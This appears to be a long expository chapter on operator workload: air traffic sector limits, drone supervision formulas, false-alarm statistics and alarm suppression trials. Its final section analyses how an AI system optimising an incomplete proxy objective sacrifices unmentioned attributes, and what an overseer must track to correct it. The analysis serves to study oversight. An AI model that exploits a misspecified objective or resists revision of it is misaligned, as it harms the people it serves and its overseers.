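| Typical number of aircraft | Routine tasks | Conflicts missed | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | By hand | 5% | 4 of 76 |
| 14.6 | By hand | 11% | 10 of 88 |
| 12.5 | Automated | 3% | 2 of 72 |
| 14.6 | Automated | 4% | 4 of 92 |

Controllers who did everything by hand missed roughly twice as many conflicts with two more aircraft, but the increase was only about six conflicts across eight people, which is suggestive at best. They also reported a significantly higher workload with more aircraft. If the pattern is real, an hour of greetings and handovers uses up attention that controllers need for conflicts once the sector is busy.

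The timing results were the opposite of Metzger and Parasuraman's. With routine tasks done by hand, the retired controllers marked conflicts 304 seconds ahead in the busier traffic and 247 seconds ahead in the lighter traffic. Claudatos suggests that controllers with time to spare kept watching a pair of aircraft until they were sure. If so, a late report can mean that a controller was overloaded or had time to wait, and the number of misses is the safer measure.

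Controllers also change how they work before they become overloaded. In another NASA simulation, which Claudatos describes, they put off tidying their displays as traffic increased and caught up later. They also changed altitudes more often and routes less often. An altitude change takes one instruction, whereas a detour takes two, because the controller must then send the aircraft back to its route. Adjustments like these probably explain why performance can hold steady for a while as traffic grows.

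### How sector limits work

Air traffic managers divide the sky into sectors, which are smaller where traffic is dense, and usually put one controller or a small team in charge of each. In the United States, every sector has a limit called a monitor alert parameter. Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues (2013) describe it as a safeguard that caps the number of aircraft below the level at which the controller's performance is expected to decline. When software forecasts that a sector will exceed its limit, it alerts the managers, who can delay or reroute flights, divide the sector or assign a second controller.

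The FAA's standard starting limit for a sector is five aircraft for every three minutes of average flight time through it, up to a maximum of 18. A sector that takes six minutes to cross therefore starts with a limit of 10, which local managers can adjust.

This amounts to 36 seconds of the controller's time per aircraft. If ten aircraft each spend six minutes in the sector, a new one arrives every 36 seconds on average. The calculation has the same form as the earlier one for alarms.

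The formula also shows why splitting a sector may not increase the number of aircraft it can handle. Suppose a sector takes nine minutes to cross, and managers split it halfway along the route. Each half takes four and a half minutes to cross and gets a limit of seven or eight, so the two controllers together may handle the same 15 aircraft as one did before. Every aircraft now needs two greetings and two handovers. Splitting by altitude works better, because an aircraft in level flight stays with one controller and each sector can keep a limit of 15.

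The number of aircraft is a crude measure of a controller's workload. Fifteen airliners following one another at the same speed make less work than ten that cross, climb and descend. Researchers have therefore looked for complexity measures that also account for the number of conflicts and the room available to resolve them. The advantage of a simple count is that managers can forecast it hours ahead from flight plans.

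### The fan-out formula for drones

A drone supervisor lets the drones fly themselves and attends to one when it needs a new target, a new route or help with a fault. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can run the fan-out. The basic formula is

number = 1 + (time a drone can be left alone / time each intervention takes)

Suppose a drone can fly for four minutes before it needs attention and each intervention takes one minute. After attending to the first drone, the supervisor has time to attend to four others before the first needs help again, so one person can supervise 1 + 4/1, or five, drones.

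With five drones the supervisor is always busy, and the schedule works only if the drones need help in a regular rotation. Otherwise they have to queue for attention, as the dials did in the monitoring model. The next table, calculated with standard queueing theory, uses the same averages of four minutes and one minute, but both times vary at random.

| Drones | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help starts |
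|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 28 seconds |
| 4 | 69% | 48 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 75 seconds |
| 6 | 88% | 108 seconds |

With five drones, the average wait is longer than the intervention itself. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), include waiting in the formula:

number = 1 + time alone / (intervention time + waiting time)

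In the example, with three drones the average wait is 28 seconds, and the formula gives a limit of 3.7 drones. With four, the wait rises to 48 seconds and the limit falls to 3.2, so three is the largest fleet within its limit, two fewer than the basic formula gave. This result is cautious, because waiting delays a drone without taking up the supervisor's time. Four or five drones might be acceptable if they can safely circle while they wait.

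Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three causes of waiting. The supervisor needs time to remember what a drone was doing, a drone may have to queue behind others, and the supervisor may not notice that it needs help. When they put delays measured in a simulation into the formula, the predicted number of drones fell by up to 67%. The main cause was the supervisor's failure to notice that a drone needed help, which the queueing example leaves out.

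They also tested a highly automated version in which the software acted unless the supervisor objected. This should have nearly eliminated queues, but the predicted number of drones still fell by 36%. If the basic formula gives five drones, a 36% cut leaves three and a 67% cut leaves only one. More automation raises the number the formula gives because each drone can be left alone for longer, but a supervisor who rarely deals with a drone may take longer to notice that it needs help. The delay that Metzger and Parasuraman found in monitoring controllers is consistent with this.

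These percentages are predictions from a formula, but Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain measured performance directly in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three performance measures and were less aware of the situation. The results also suggested that performance declines markedly once a person is busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor in the example could supervise four drones, at 69%, but not five.

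The limit of somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles is similar to the results for air traffic controllers, who did much worse with 17 aircraft than with 11, but this may be a coincidence because the missiles flew themselves and needed only occasional new orders. The 70% figure is more useful for other jobs because it depends on how much time the work takes, not on the number of machines.

### Rank the signals, add people or cap the load

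Ranking is the only one of these strategies that works after a failure has produced dozens of messages. It puts the urgent work first but doesn't reduce the total, so it suits a situation like Qantas flight 32, where the rest could wait. It also depends on designers knowing which action matters most. In the 737 MAX crashes, the most insistent signal was the shaking control column, which was a false stall warning.

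Extra people help most with work that can be separated from the main task, such as looking out of a cabin window, talking to passengers or taking over aircraft at another altitude. They help less when everything depends on a single diagnosis. In Toledo, two operators at the console still took almost an hour to trace the naphtha to its source. Briefing newcomers also takes up the time of the person who is already overloaded, so extra people are more useful if they are there from the start.

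A cap on workload prevents overload if someone can control how much work arrives. Managers can hold an airliner on the ground or refuse to give a supervisor a fifth drone. No one can delay the failures that follow when an engine bursts, though the crew can sometimes gain time by circling.

Caps based on averages also rely on demands arriving independently. If a change in the wind makes all four drones need help at once, the last one waits three minutes instead of the usual 48 seconds. When a single cause can affect every machine, the cap has to depend on how long the last one can safely wait.

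## False alarms, and whether removing alarms helps

Engineers can't stop an upset from causing several faults at once, but they can decide how many alarms those faults set off. In trials, they have removed between half and 98% of the alarms. Operators usually liked the result, but it is less clear that they handled the faults better.

### Too many alarms, or too many worthless ones

The broken pump described in the first section set off 24 alarms, all of them correct. A faulty sensor can also set off 24 alarms in ten minutes, when nothing else in the plant is wrong. The operator faces a flood in both cases, but needs help seeing that the alarms share a cause when the pump breaks, and needs someone to repair the sensor when the alarms are false. After false alarms, the operator also has a reason to doubt the next one.

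Stanton and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which Kragt and Bonten found that only 7% of alarms led to action. The other 93% were not necessarily false, since some may have repeated what the operator already knew and others may have shown that an earlier action had worked. Kortlandt and Kragt, also in 1983, took the small number of actions as a sign that operators used alarms mainly to keep track of the plant. Engineers can preserve that information without sounding a horn by moving it to a status display.

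### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector checks a machine over and over. It catches 99% of faults and misfires in 1% of the checks when nothing is wrong, and one check in 1,000 coincides with a fault. In 100,000 checks, the results on average are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

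Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, or about 9%. Checks without a fault are so much more common that a 1% error rate among them produces ten times as many alarms as the faults do. In general, if faults are present in a share *b* of checks, and the detector catches a share *h* of them and misfires in a share *f* of the other checks, the share of alarms that are correct is

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

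Catching every fault instead of 99% would barely change the share of alarms that are correct. Reducing the misfires from 1% to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms correct, but for 90% to be correct, the detector could misfire only about once in 9,000 checks. The rate of faults matters just as much. If one check in 100 coincided with a fault, half of the original detector's alarms would be correct. An operator therefore has more reason to believe the same alarm during an upset than during normal operation. Better maintenance makes faults rarer, so it increases the share of alarms that are false.

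Engineers can also require two detectors to agree. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 98 of the 100 faults, one fewer than a single detector, and gives only ten false alarms, so 91% of its alarms are correct. But two sensors on the same shaking pipe may misfire together, which would remove much of the benefit.

Many false alarms come from alarm limits set too close to normal readings. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2000), a report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that designers who want to catch as many disturbances as possible may set a limit within a reading's normal range of variation. Moving the limit outward removes those alarms but delays the alarm for a real fault.

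### How people treat alarms they expect to be false

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered supplies, which required mental arithmetic, while an automatic monitor inspected containers of the finished product. When the monitor raised an alarm, a student had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass. The experimenters varied how many containers were bad, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were correct, and told the students how reliable the monitor was.

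When only 10% of alarms were correct, the students responded to about 16% of them by the second half of the experiment. They responded to nearly all alarms when 70% or 90% were correct. In the three groups where no more than 50% of alarms were correct, 16 of the 35 students ignored at least 90% of them. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

Ignoring the least reliable alarms was sensible under the rules of the experiment. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so a student who ignored every alarm in the 10% group would be right nine times out of ten and have more time for the orders. Answering a few at random is harder to defend. Students in that group who answered some alarms and ignored others answered about 20% of them, which on average would make them right only 74% of the time.

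A missed fault usually costs more than a needless response. If a share *p* of alarms are correct, responding to all of them is worthwhile when

*p* × cost of a missed fault > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless response

Responding to the 9% detector is worthwhile only if missing a fault does at least about ten times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. That is easily true when responding means walking over to look at a pump, but it may not be when responding means stopping the whole plant.

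False alarms also slow people down. Manzey and his co-authors cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and others, in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct and took much longer when only 25% were.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check alarms against the underlying data, and hardly anyone ignored alarms any more. Each check took about eight seconds and kept the students from working on the orders. Even when only one in ten alarms was correct, they checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%. That fell to 82% when 70% of alarms were correct, because the students more often acted without checking.

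Checking the alarms took time from the other task. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students completed about 61 orders each, compared with 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, yet only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. A fourth experiment, which added an extra task, showed that the benefit depended on how much other work people had. An earlier study by Bliss and Dunn also found that people ignore more alarms when their workload is higher.

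If each check takes eight seconds, an operator using the 9% detector would spend about 89 seconds checking alarms for every real fault. The operator has time for this on a quiet shift but not during a flood. Unreliable alarms therefore do the most harm when an operator is busy or has nothing to check them against.

The students also worked with the alarms for only an hour or so, while operators work with theirs for years. Stanton and his co-authors cite Hale and Glendon's argument that each false alarm makes an operator more likely to assume that the next one is false too. They also cite a 1989 paper in which Robert Sorkin reported that people regularly disabled warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants. Making a disabled alarm more accurate can't win back operators' trust, because they no longer hear it.

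### Ways to cut the number of alarms

The most thorough remedy is alarm rationalization, in which a team reviews each alarm and asks what fault it indicates, what the operator should do, how long the operator has to respond, and what happens if nobody does. The team removes any alarm that calls for no action and gives each of the rest a limit and a priority. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a page on an engineering forum, recommends doing this in a group and considering the consequences of a missed alarm before choosing its priority.

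This work is slow on a large plant. A team that spent ten minutes on each alarm on an offshore platform with 10,000 alarms would need nearly 1,700 hours. Teams can save time by starting with the alarms that sound most often, since a few of them can make up much of a flood, as they did at Toledo. But an alarm that sounds once in five years may deserve a careful review more than any of these.

Alarm priorities also need review. In a university dissertation on plant alarm data, Hills found that engineers gave high priority to five or six times as many alarms as the standards recommend. If the recommended share is 5%, more than a quarter of the alarms were high priority. Hills also estimated that targeted suppression could cut alarm rates by 30%.

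Other remedies change when an alarm sounds. The reactor alarm in the first section comes on at 3.6 bar and clears only below 3.5, a gap engineers call a deadband. A wider deadband prevents more repeats but leaves the alarm on for longer after the pressure has recovered. A delay makes the software wait until the reading has been past its limit for, for example, ten seconds, so a brief spike doesn't set off the alarm. But it also gives the operator less time to respond. If the pressure rises by 0.02 bar a second, it takes 20 seconds to get from the alarm limit to 4.0 bar, where the protective system activates, and a ten-second delay leaves the operator only half of that time.

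State-based suppression hides alarms that are expected in the plant's current condition, such as low pressure during start-up or low flow from a pump that has stopped. Grouping replaces several related alarms with one. The table shows such rules applied in turn to the 24 alarms from the broken pump.

| Rule | Alarms hidden or merged | Left on the list after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24 |
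| A "very high" or "very low" alarm replaces the milder one | Feed flow low; drum level high; column bottom level low | 21 |
| Pump stopped: hide the low pressure and flows it causes | Pump outlet pressure; feed flow very low; four tube flows | 15 |
| Heater shut down: hide its normal consequences | Fuel valve closed; fuel pressure low | 13 |
| Show the four tube temperatures as one alarm | Four become one | 10 |

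The list is now short enough to read at a glance, and the stopped pump, the hot tubes and the heater shutdown are easy to find. But the two milder level alarms sound before the stronger ones replace them, so the operator will have heard roughly 12 alarms, which is still a flood by the usual definition.

The guide *Principles for alarm systems design* calls grouped alarms "aggregated alarms" and notes that they can describe the state of a system more precisely than a single measurement. It also recommends showing a set of key alarms, including all the important safety alarms, on a display that remains usable during an overload.

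Operators can also hide an alarm themselves for a limited time, which is called shelving. This is useful when, for example, a technician is repairing a sensor and the operator doesn't want its alarms until the work is finished. But a shelved alarm may stay hidden when it starts to matter, as the absorber tower alarms did at Toledo. Instrumentation Tools therefore recommends controls that bring a shelved alarm back when it is relevant again.

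### Did operators do better with fewer alarms?

The older trials gave mixed results. In 1985, according to the NRC report, Baker and colleagues had seven crews of two handle simulated nuclear plant faults, using alarm systems with and without a filter that removed about half of the alarms. The filter had little effect. Crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but 51% of those that came late, when many alarms were already on. None of the systems improved detection of the late events. The trial changed the display along with the filter, so it can't separate their effects.

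Fujita tested a Mitsubishi system in the late 1980s with nine crews of three. The system coloured alarms by urgency and lowered the priority of alarms that followed from others. Crews didn't find the first fault any sooner, but they found a second one sooner in three of four scenarios. In a 1992 trial with 15 licensed operators, Fink and colleagues hid the alarms that normally follow a reactor and turbine trip. Operators missed half as many of the unusual alarms as they did with a typical panel. In both trials, removing or downgrading the expected alarms seems to have helped operators notice unexpected problems.

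Stanton and colleagues describe a more discouraging result that Sanquist and Fujita got in 1989. Logic removed 80% of the alarms and colours showed how urgent the rest were, yet operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. Sanquist and Fujita suggested that the operators might have been diagnosing more effectively. Stanton and colleagues thought the operators had to search for information that the missing alarms would have given them. The longer recovery time fits the second explanation better, but the trial changed both the colours and the number of alarms, so it can't show which explanation is right.

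O'Hara and his co-authors designed their experiment to avoid this kind of confusion. They brought six two-person crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland to a full simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The crews tried eight alarm designs, which combined three displays with different amounts of alarm reduction:

- The displays were a panel of about 1,400 fixed tiles, a mixture of fewer tiles and a message list, and a version with alarms built into diagrams of the plant.
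- With no reduction, crews received every alarm. Removing nuisance alarms cut the number to about half, and removing redundant ones as well cut it to about a quarter.
- The removed alarms either went to a separate low-priority list or stayed off the screens until an operator asked for them.

Each crew faced an easy and a difficult scenario with every design, which made 96 runs. All the crews detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The designs did not significantly affect the state of the plant and had only a few modest effects on the operators' performance, workload and awareness of the situation. Most of these effects depended on how difficult the scenario was.

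O'Hara and colleagues concluded that no flaw in the experiment had hidden larger effects. All eight designs were good, and the control room provided enough other information for the operators to adapt. When alarms became numerous, many operators switched from the message list to the tiles. One stopped using alarms altogether after recognizing a disturbance and worked from the plant diagrams.

This explanation is plausible, but six crews are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The result also comes from good alarm systems in a well-equipped control room, so it does not show that operators with a poor alarm list and few other displays would do equally well with four times as many alarms.

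All 12 operators ranked the version with no reduction last, and ten ranked the maximum reduction first. Ten preferred to have the removed alarms off the screens rather than on a separate list, which they thought might distract them or lead someone to read the wrong list. But they didn't want the alarms deleted. After a reactor trip, for instance, they used many of them to confirm that equipment had responded as it should.

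A larger cut in alarms produced a similar split between comfort and performance. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* reports a 2021 simulator study with 11 working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. A refrigeration compressor tripped, and while the operators were isolating the plant, a valve that their screens showed as closed stayed open. Each operator handled four versions of the problem, with about 250 alarms or about five, and with or without software that automatically put the plant into a safe state. The software cut the operator's moves from about 120 to eight.

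Operators reported a substantially lower workload with five alarms than with 250, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas. The experimenters measured the gas burned from the first alarm until the operator identified the valve problem, so removing 98% of the alarms apparently did little to help operators find it. That makes sense if none of the remaining alarms pointed to the valve. The safe-state software reduced both the workload and the gas burned. Operators had known this software for years but were new to the five-alarm system, which may have favoured the software somewhat. Even so, the study is good evidence that automating routine actions can help where removing alarms does not.

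Organizing the alarms better is another option. In Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, Bullemer and colleagues describe a trial with 45 operators from Sasol's synthetic fuel plants in South Africa. The operators faced six simulated floods averaging 110 alarms in ten minutes, only about 30 of them distinct. They had to say where each problem was, which alarms mattered most and what was wrong. Some used only an ordinary list, while others also had an overview that sorted the alarms by equipment, either stacked in panels or laid out along a timeline.

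The trainers taught everyone to pick one area of the plant, read its alarms as a pattern and acknowledge them together. Operators who worked this way understood the floods better with each of the three displays, and the benefit was greatest with the timeline. Part of the difference may reflect ability, because nobody assigned the strategy at random and better operators may have been more willing to use it.

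Many operators went back to their old habits despite the training. Some thought they were doing better that way, because they noticed fewer alarms and so were less aware of what they were missing. This is a reason to be careful with the workload ratings in the ethylene study. An operator with five alarms may feel less burdened because the job is easier or because the screen no longer shows how much is going wrong, and a workload questionnaire doesn't show which.

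### Software that predicts, advises or says less

Software can also give operators more time by predicting alarms. *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, by Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 61 chemical engineering students diagnosed faults in a simulated distillation unit, with and without early warnings. The warnings came on average about 28 seconds before the alarms. Students took 124 seconds to reach a diagnosis with the warnings and 144 seconds without them. Their accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, was not significantly different, at 0.65 with the warnings and 0.70 without.

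Early warnings may have hurt the weakest students, which the average doesn't show. The weakest third scored 0.46 without the warnings and 0.29 with them, while the best third scored 0.94 either way. This is only a hint, because Adhitya and colleagues formed these groups afterwards from the same scores, and the weakest group had just 20 students. Students who were unsure of the cause could plausibly have treated the extra warnings as a reason to decide sooner.

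Recent work on AI aids has mostly tested the software more thoroughly than its effect on operators. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to explain readings from a reactor test rig. In a case study, the assistant quoted the readings accurately and flagged impossible ones, such as a negative flow. The paper concludes that plain language reduces an operator's mental load, but good answers alone can't establish that, since an operator also has to read them, and a paragraph takes longer to read than an alarm. GPT-4o is now well behind the leading models, so newer assistants may give better answers, but operators would still need time to read them.

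For a more direct comparison, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups at a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had an unimproved alarm system, the second had a rationalized one, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser. One of the three scenarios included an alarm flood. Comparing the fourth group with the third can show what the AI adds to the other two improvements, whereas comparing it with the first would mix the effects of all three.

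Amazu and her co-authors also looked for signs that an operator is about to fail. They used records that a control system already keeps, such as when people acknowledge or silence alarms and which screens they open. If such signs prove reliable in working control rooms, software could offer help or call a colleague before the operator asks.

The clearest measured benefit comes from an assistant that left out words. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Beforehand, participants heard about either most of the coming problems or only a few.

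A voice assistant announced the problems. The ordinary version named each one in full, in the order they occurred, for example "drone 3, battery low". When it ran out of speaking time, it could only beep. The other version could shorten alerts based on what the participant already knew. It could say just "battery low" to someone who expected drone 3's battery to fail, and use the time it saved to announce another problem. A full alert took 1.5 to 3 times as long as a shortened one.

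Participants with the shorter alerts detected more problems and detected them sooner, with no evidence of a higher mental load. They understood the shorter alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. The benefit was largest for people who had heard about only a few of the problems, because the assistant alerted them to more of the problems they did not expect.

Das and colleagues used the briefing to control what each participant knew. In a control room, the assistant would have to guess what an operator remembers from a handover six hours earlier, and a wrong guess could leave the operator with an incomplete warning. The experiment therefore shows that people can fill in what an assistant leaves out when it judges their knowledge well, but not how often an assistant would judge correctly over a long shift.

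### What a hidden alarm can cost

One of the rules applied to the broken pump hides "fuel valve closed" after the heater shuts down, because the valve is expected to close then. The alarm is redundant as long as the valve does close. If the valve sticks open, fuel keeps flowing into a hot heater, and the operator sees the same short list as before. Without the rule, the only sign of the fault would have been that "fuel valve closed" was missing from the list.

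Engineers can deal with this case by adding an alarm that sounds when the valve fails to close within a few seconds, so the operator doesn't have to notice that a message is missing. But somebody has to think of the stuck valve first, and the NRC report points out that designers cannot anticipate every disturbance. The Halden operators did not miss any important alarm in 16 scenarios, which is reassuring about the faults that experts chose for the test but weaker evidence about faults that nobody thought of. One operator said that preferring the maximum alarm reduction assumed the logic was 100% correct.

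Keeping hidden alarms available on request helps only if operators look at them. Operators at Halden were reluctant to scroll through message lists and mostly stopped when they became busy. They are therefore least likely to find a hidden alarm during a flood, when suppression hides the most alarms. They also didn't want to adjust the amount of suppression during an event, because a colleague who didn't know about the change could misread the screens.

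How much a plant loses by hiding an unreliable alarm depends on whether anybody still uses it. Suppose ten of 100 alarms are correct. The students in Manzey's first experiment who could not tell which alarms were real answered about 16% of them, so they would have caught one or two of the ten. Hiding all 100 would have made little difference. The students who could check made the right decision on 98%, so they must have caught at least eight of the ten, and hiding the alarms would have lost nearly all of these. Giving operators a quick way to check an alarm they have learned to ignore would make it useful again, even though the alarm may look safe to remove.

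Making an alarm more accurate, where possible, is therefore better than hiding it. Repairing a sensor removes false alarms without removing any warnings, and adding a deadband removes repeats while keeping the first alarm. Suppression rules are riskier, and their mistakes are harder to find. The log records every nuisance alarm, so engineers can count them and fix the most frequent ones first. But if a rule hides a real warning, engineers may not notice until the fault causes damage.

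One way to look for such mistakes is to run the rules on records of past upsets. At Toledo, the high-flow alarm that could have led the operators to the naphtha sounded 22 times in one minute. A rule that silenced any alarm sounding more than ten times a minute would have hidden it as a nuisance, while one that kept the alarm on until the flow had stayed normal for a minute would have turned the 22 alarms into one.

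## What revising an AI objective asks of a person

A suppression rule hides only the alarms it covers, but an AI system may sacrifice anything its objective doesn't mention. The person who repairs the objective therefore has to keep track of everything people care about, including things nobody has written down. Repeated repairs can work in theory under strict conditions. In experiments, people who listed what they wanted from a decision left out about half of their goals.

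### An objective that covers part of what matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by *L* attributes, the features that matter to the person an AI system serves. The person's utility, *U*, rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. A state *s* is a set of values for all *L* attributes. It is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is the amount of resources the state uses minus the amount available.

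The system receives a proxy objective that mentions only *J* of the *L* attributes. *J* is capped below *L* because engineering and human thinking both limit how much anyone can specify. The system then raises the proxy objective as far as it can. The proxy doesn't reward lowering the other attributes, but the system can use their resources to raise the ones it mentions. If the system settles in one state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

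That may be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. Pursuing a fixed proxy objective becomes arbitrarily costly when two conditions hold:

- For every utility level *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

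Then, for any level of utility, however low, a system that fully optimizes the proxy objective will end up at or below it if the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the objective mentions and however the system optimizes it.

The proof starts with the state that scores highest on the proxy objective among all possible states whose utility is at least *u*. If an attribute that the proxy omits can still fall, the system can lower it a little further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher. The highest-scoring state overall must therefore have a utility below *u*.

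Diminishing returns are a common reason for the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute *i* as

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

which is the gain in utility per unit of resource spent on it. If every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute rises, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually do harm. (Their proof also requires that utility and resource use are sums with one term per attribute, and that raising an attribute never becomes almost free.)

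### A recommendation service that improves and then gets worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy objective.

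Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7. The squares total 100, so nothing can rise unless something else falls. If the system takes equally from diversity and well-being, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
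| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The service gets better until all four attributes are at 5. After that it gets worse, although the proxy objective keeps rising, and by the fifth row the whole gain is gone.

The turning point comes when all four attributes have the same sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. Raising any attribute by one unit adds 1 to utility, and small increases use resources at a rate of twice the attribute's value, so the sensitivity is 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so a unit of resource adds seven times as much utility when used for revenue. When every attribute is at 5, all four sensitivities are 0.1 and no trade can increase utility. Beyond that point, the system moves resources to attributes where they add less utility.

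An overseer therefore has to step in when the attributes reach 5. The overseer is responsible for noticing omissions and revising the proxy objective. An omission is an attribute that matters to people but is missing from the objective, as diversity and well-being are here.

The possible damage in this example is limited. The formula makes sense only if no attribute can go below zero, so utility never drops below about 14.1. A much larger loss would be possible only if an unmentioned attribute could fall much further.

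### When revision is sure to help

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the overseer step in at regular intervals. Each time, the overseer sees the current state and keeps the proxy objective, replaces it or switches the system off.

Regular reviews alone do not guarantee any improvement. A wasteful system could destroy most of the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue and still raise its proxy objective. With the worst such system, the overseer's best option is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing.

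With three further conditions, each step is certain to improve on the last:

- The system wastes nothing. It lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as it must to raise the ones in the objective.
- The system moves slowly compared with the time between revisions. Its speed multiplied by that time must be small enough that the ranking of attributes behind the current objective still holds at the next review.
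- The objective always contains the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity, valued as the person values them in the current state.

The system must also leave the overseer free to change the objective.

The condition on speed becomes stricter as the service approaches its best state. Suppose revenue and engagement each rise by 0.5 a day, while the other two again fall by the same amount. After a review at 1, utility takes 12 days to fall back to its level at the review. After a review at 4 it takes less than four days, and after a review at 4.9 only about ten hours. So the reviews have to become more frequent or the system has to slow down.

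The overseer also can't tell from the proxy objective alone when to step in. A system that wastes nothing may still draw only on diversity and leave well-being at 7. When revenue and engagement each reach 5, diversity is down to 1 and utility is 18, but the proxy objective is 10, the same as when utility was 20. On this path, utility peaked earlier, at 19.4, when revenue, engagement and diversity were all about 4.1.

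The guarantee also ends at that moment, before the system reaches the best state. Three attributes now tie for the highest sensitivity, but the objective can include only two. Resources spent on well-being would do more good elsewhere, but the overseer has no way to make the system take from well-being, and it might take from the third tied attribute instead. In general, the guarantee lasts until the top *J* + 1 sensitivities are equal. Until then, it ensures that utility rises at every step, but not by any minimum amount.

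### What the overseer has to keep track of

The proxy objective in the example mentions two attributes, but the overseer has to rank all four at every review. For each attribute, the overseer must know how much good a little more of it would do and how much of the shared resource it would use. With 20 attributes, that makes 40 quantities to check, even if the objective mentions only five. The other 15 need as much attention as the five, because they are the ones the system takes the shared resource from.

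This requirement is hard to reconcile with the reason for using a proxy objective. The designers left out well-being because it was extremely hard to measure, yet the guarantee depends on the overseer being able to see the level of well-being at every review. An overseer with only a rough idea of that level may rank well-being wrongly and leave it out when it matters most.

When an objective is full, the overseer also has to remove an attribute for each one added, and then keep watching the attributes that were removed. Suppose the overseer of the recommendation service comes back late and finds revenue and engagement at 7 and diversity and well-being at 1. Diversity and well-being now have the highest sensitivities, and since the objective has room for only two attributes, the overseer has to remove revenue and engagement to add them. The system then returns towards the state where all four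 attributes are at 5. If nobody intervenes there, it continues until revenue and engagement have fallen to 0.

The objective also has to reflect how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Five attributes form 10 pairs and 20 form 190, just as aircraft do in a controller's sector. The overseer may not have to judge each pair separately. If every attribute has a fixed weight, 19 ratios between weights determine all 190 trade-offs, and an efficient sorting method can rank 20 attributes in about 62 comparisons. The number of pairs is therefore a better guide to how many conflicts could arise than to how many decisions the overseer must make.

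Fixed weights work only if the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the others. In the recommendation service, utility is a sum, so the overseer can work out each sensitivity separately and then compare them. But diverse content may do more good in a healthy community than in a hostile one. If so, the overseer has to consider diversity and community health together, and people can weigh only about four interacting variables at once.

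### Holding the other attributes still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that raises the attributes in its objective while keeping all others unchanged. Every gain in the proxy objective is then a real gain, so the overseer can leave the system alone without risking a loss.

But the gain may be zero. If the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, and must hold diversity and well-being there, the squares of those two use 98 of the 100 units. The remaining 2 units don't allow revenue and engagement to total more than 2, so utility stays at 16.

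The two approaches work better together. At each review, the overseer puts the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes in the objective, and the system keeps the others fixed. In the example, the overseer might start with revenue and diversity. Their squares can total at most 50, so the system does best by bringing both to 5, which raises utility to 18. The overseer then chooses engagement and well-being, the system brings both to 5, and utility reaches its maximum of 20.

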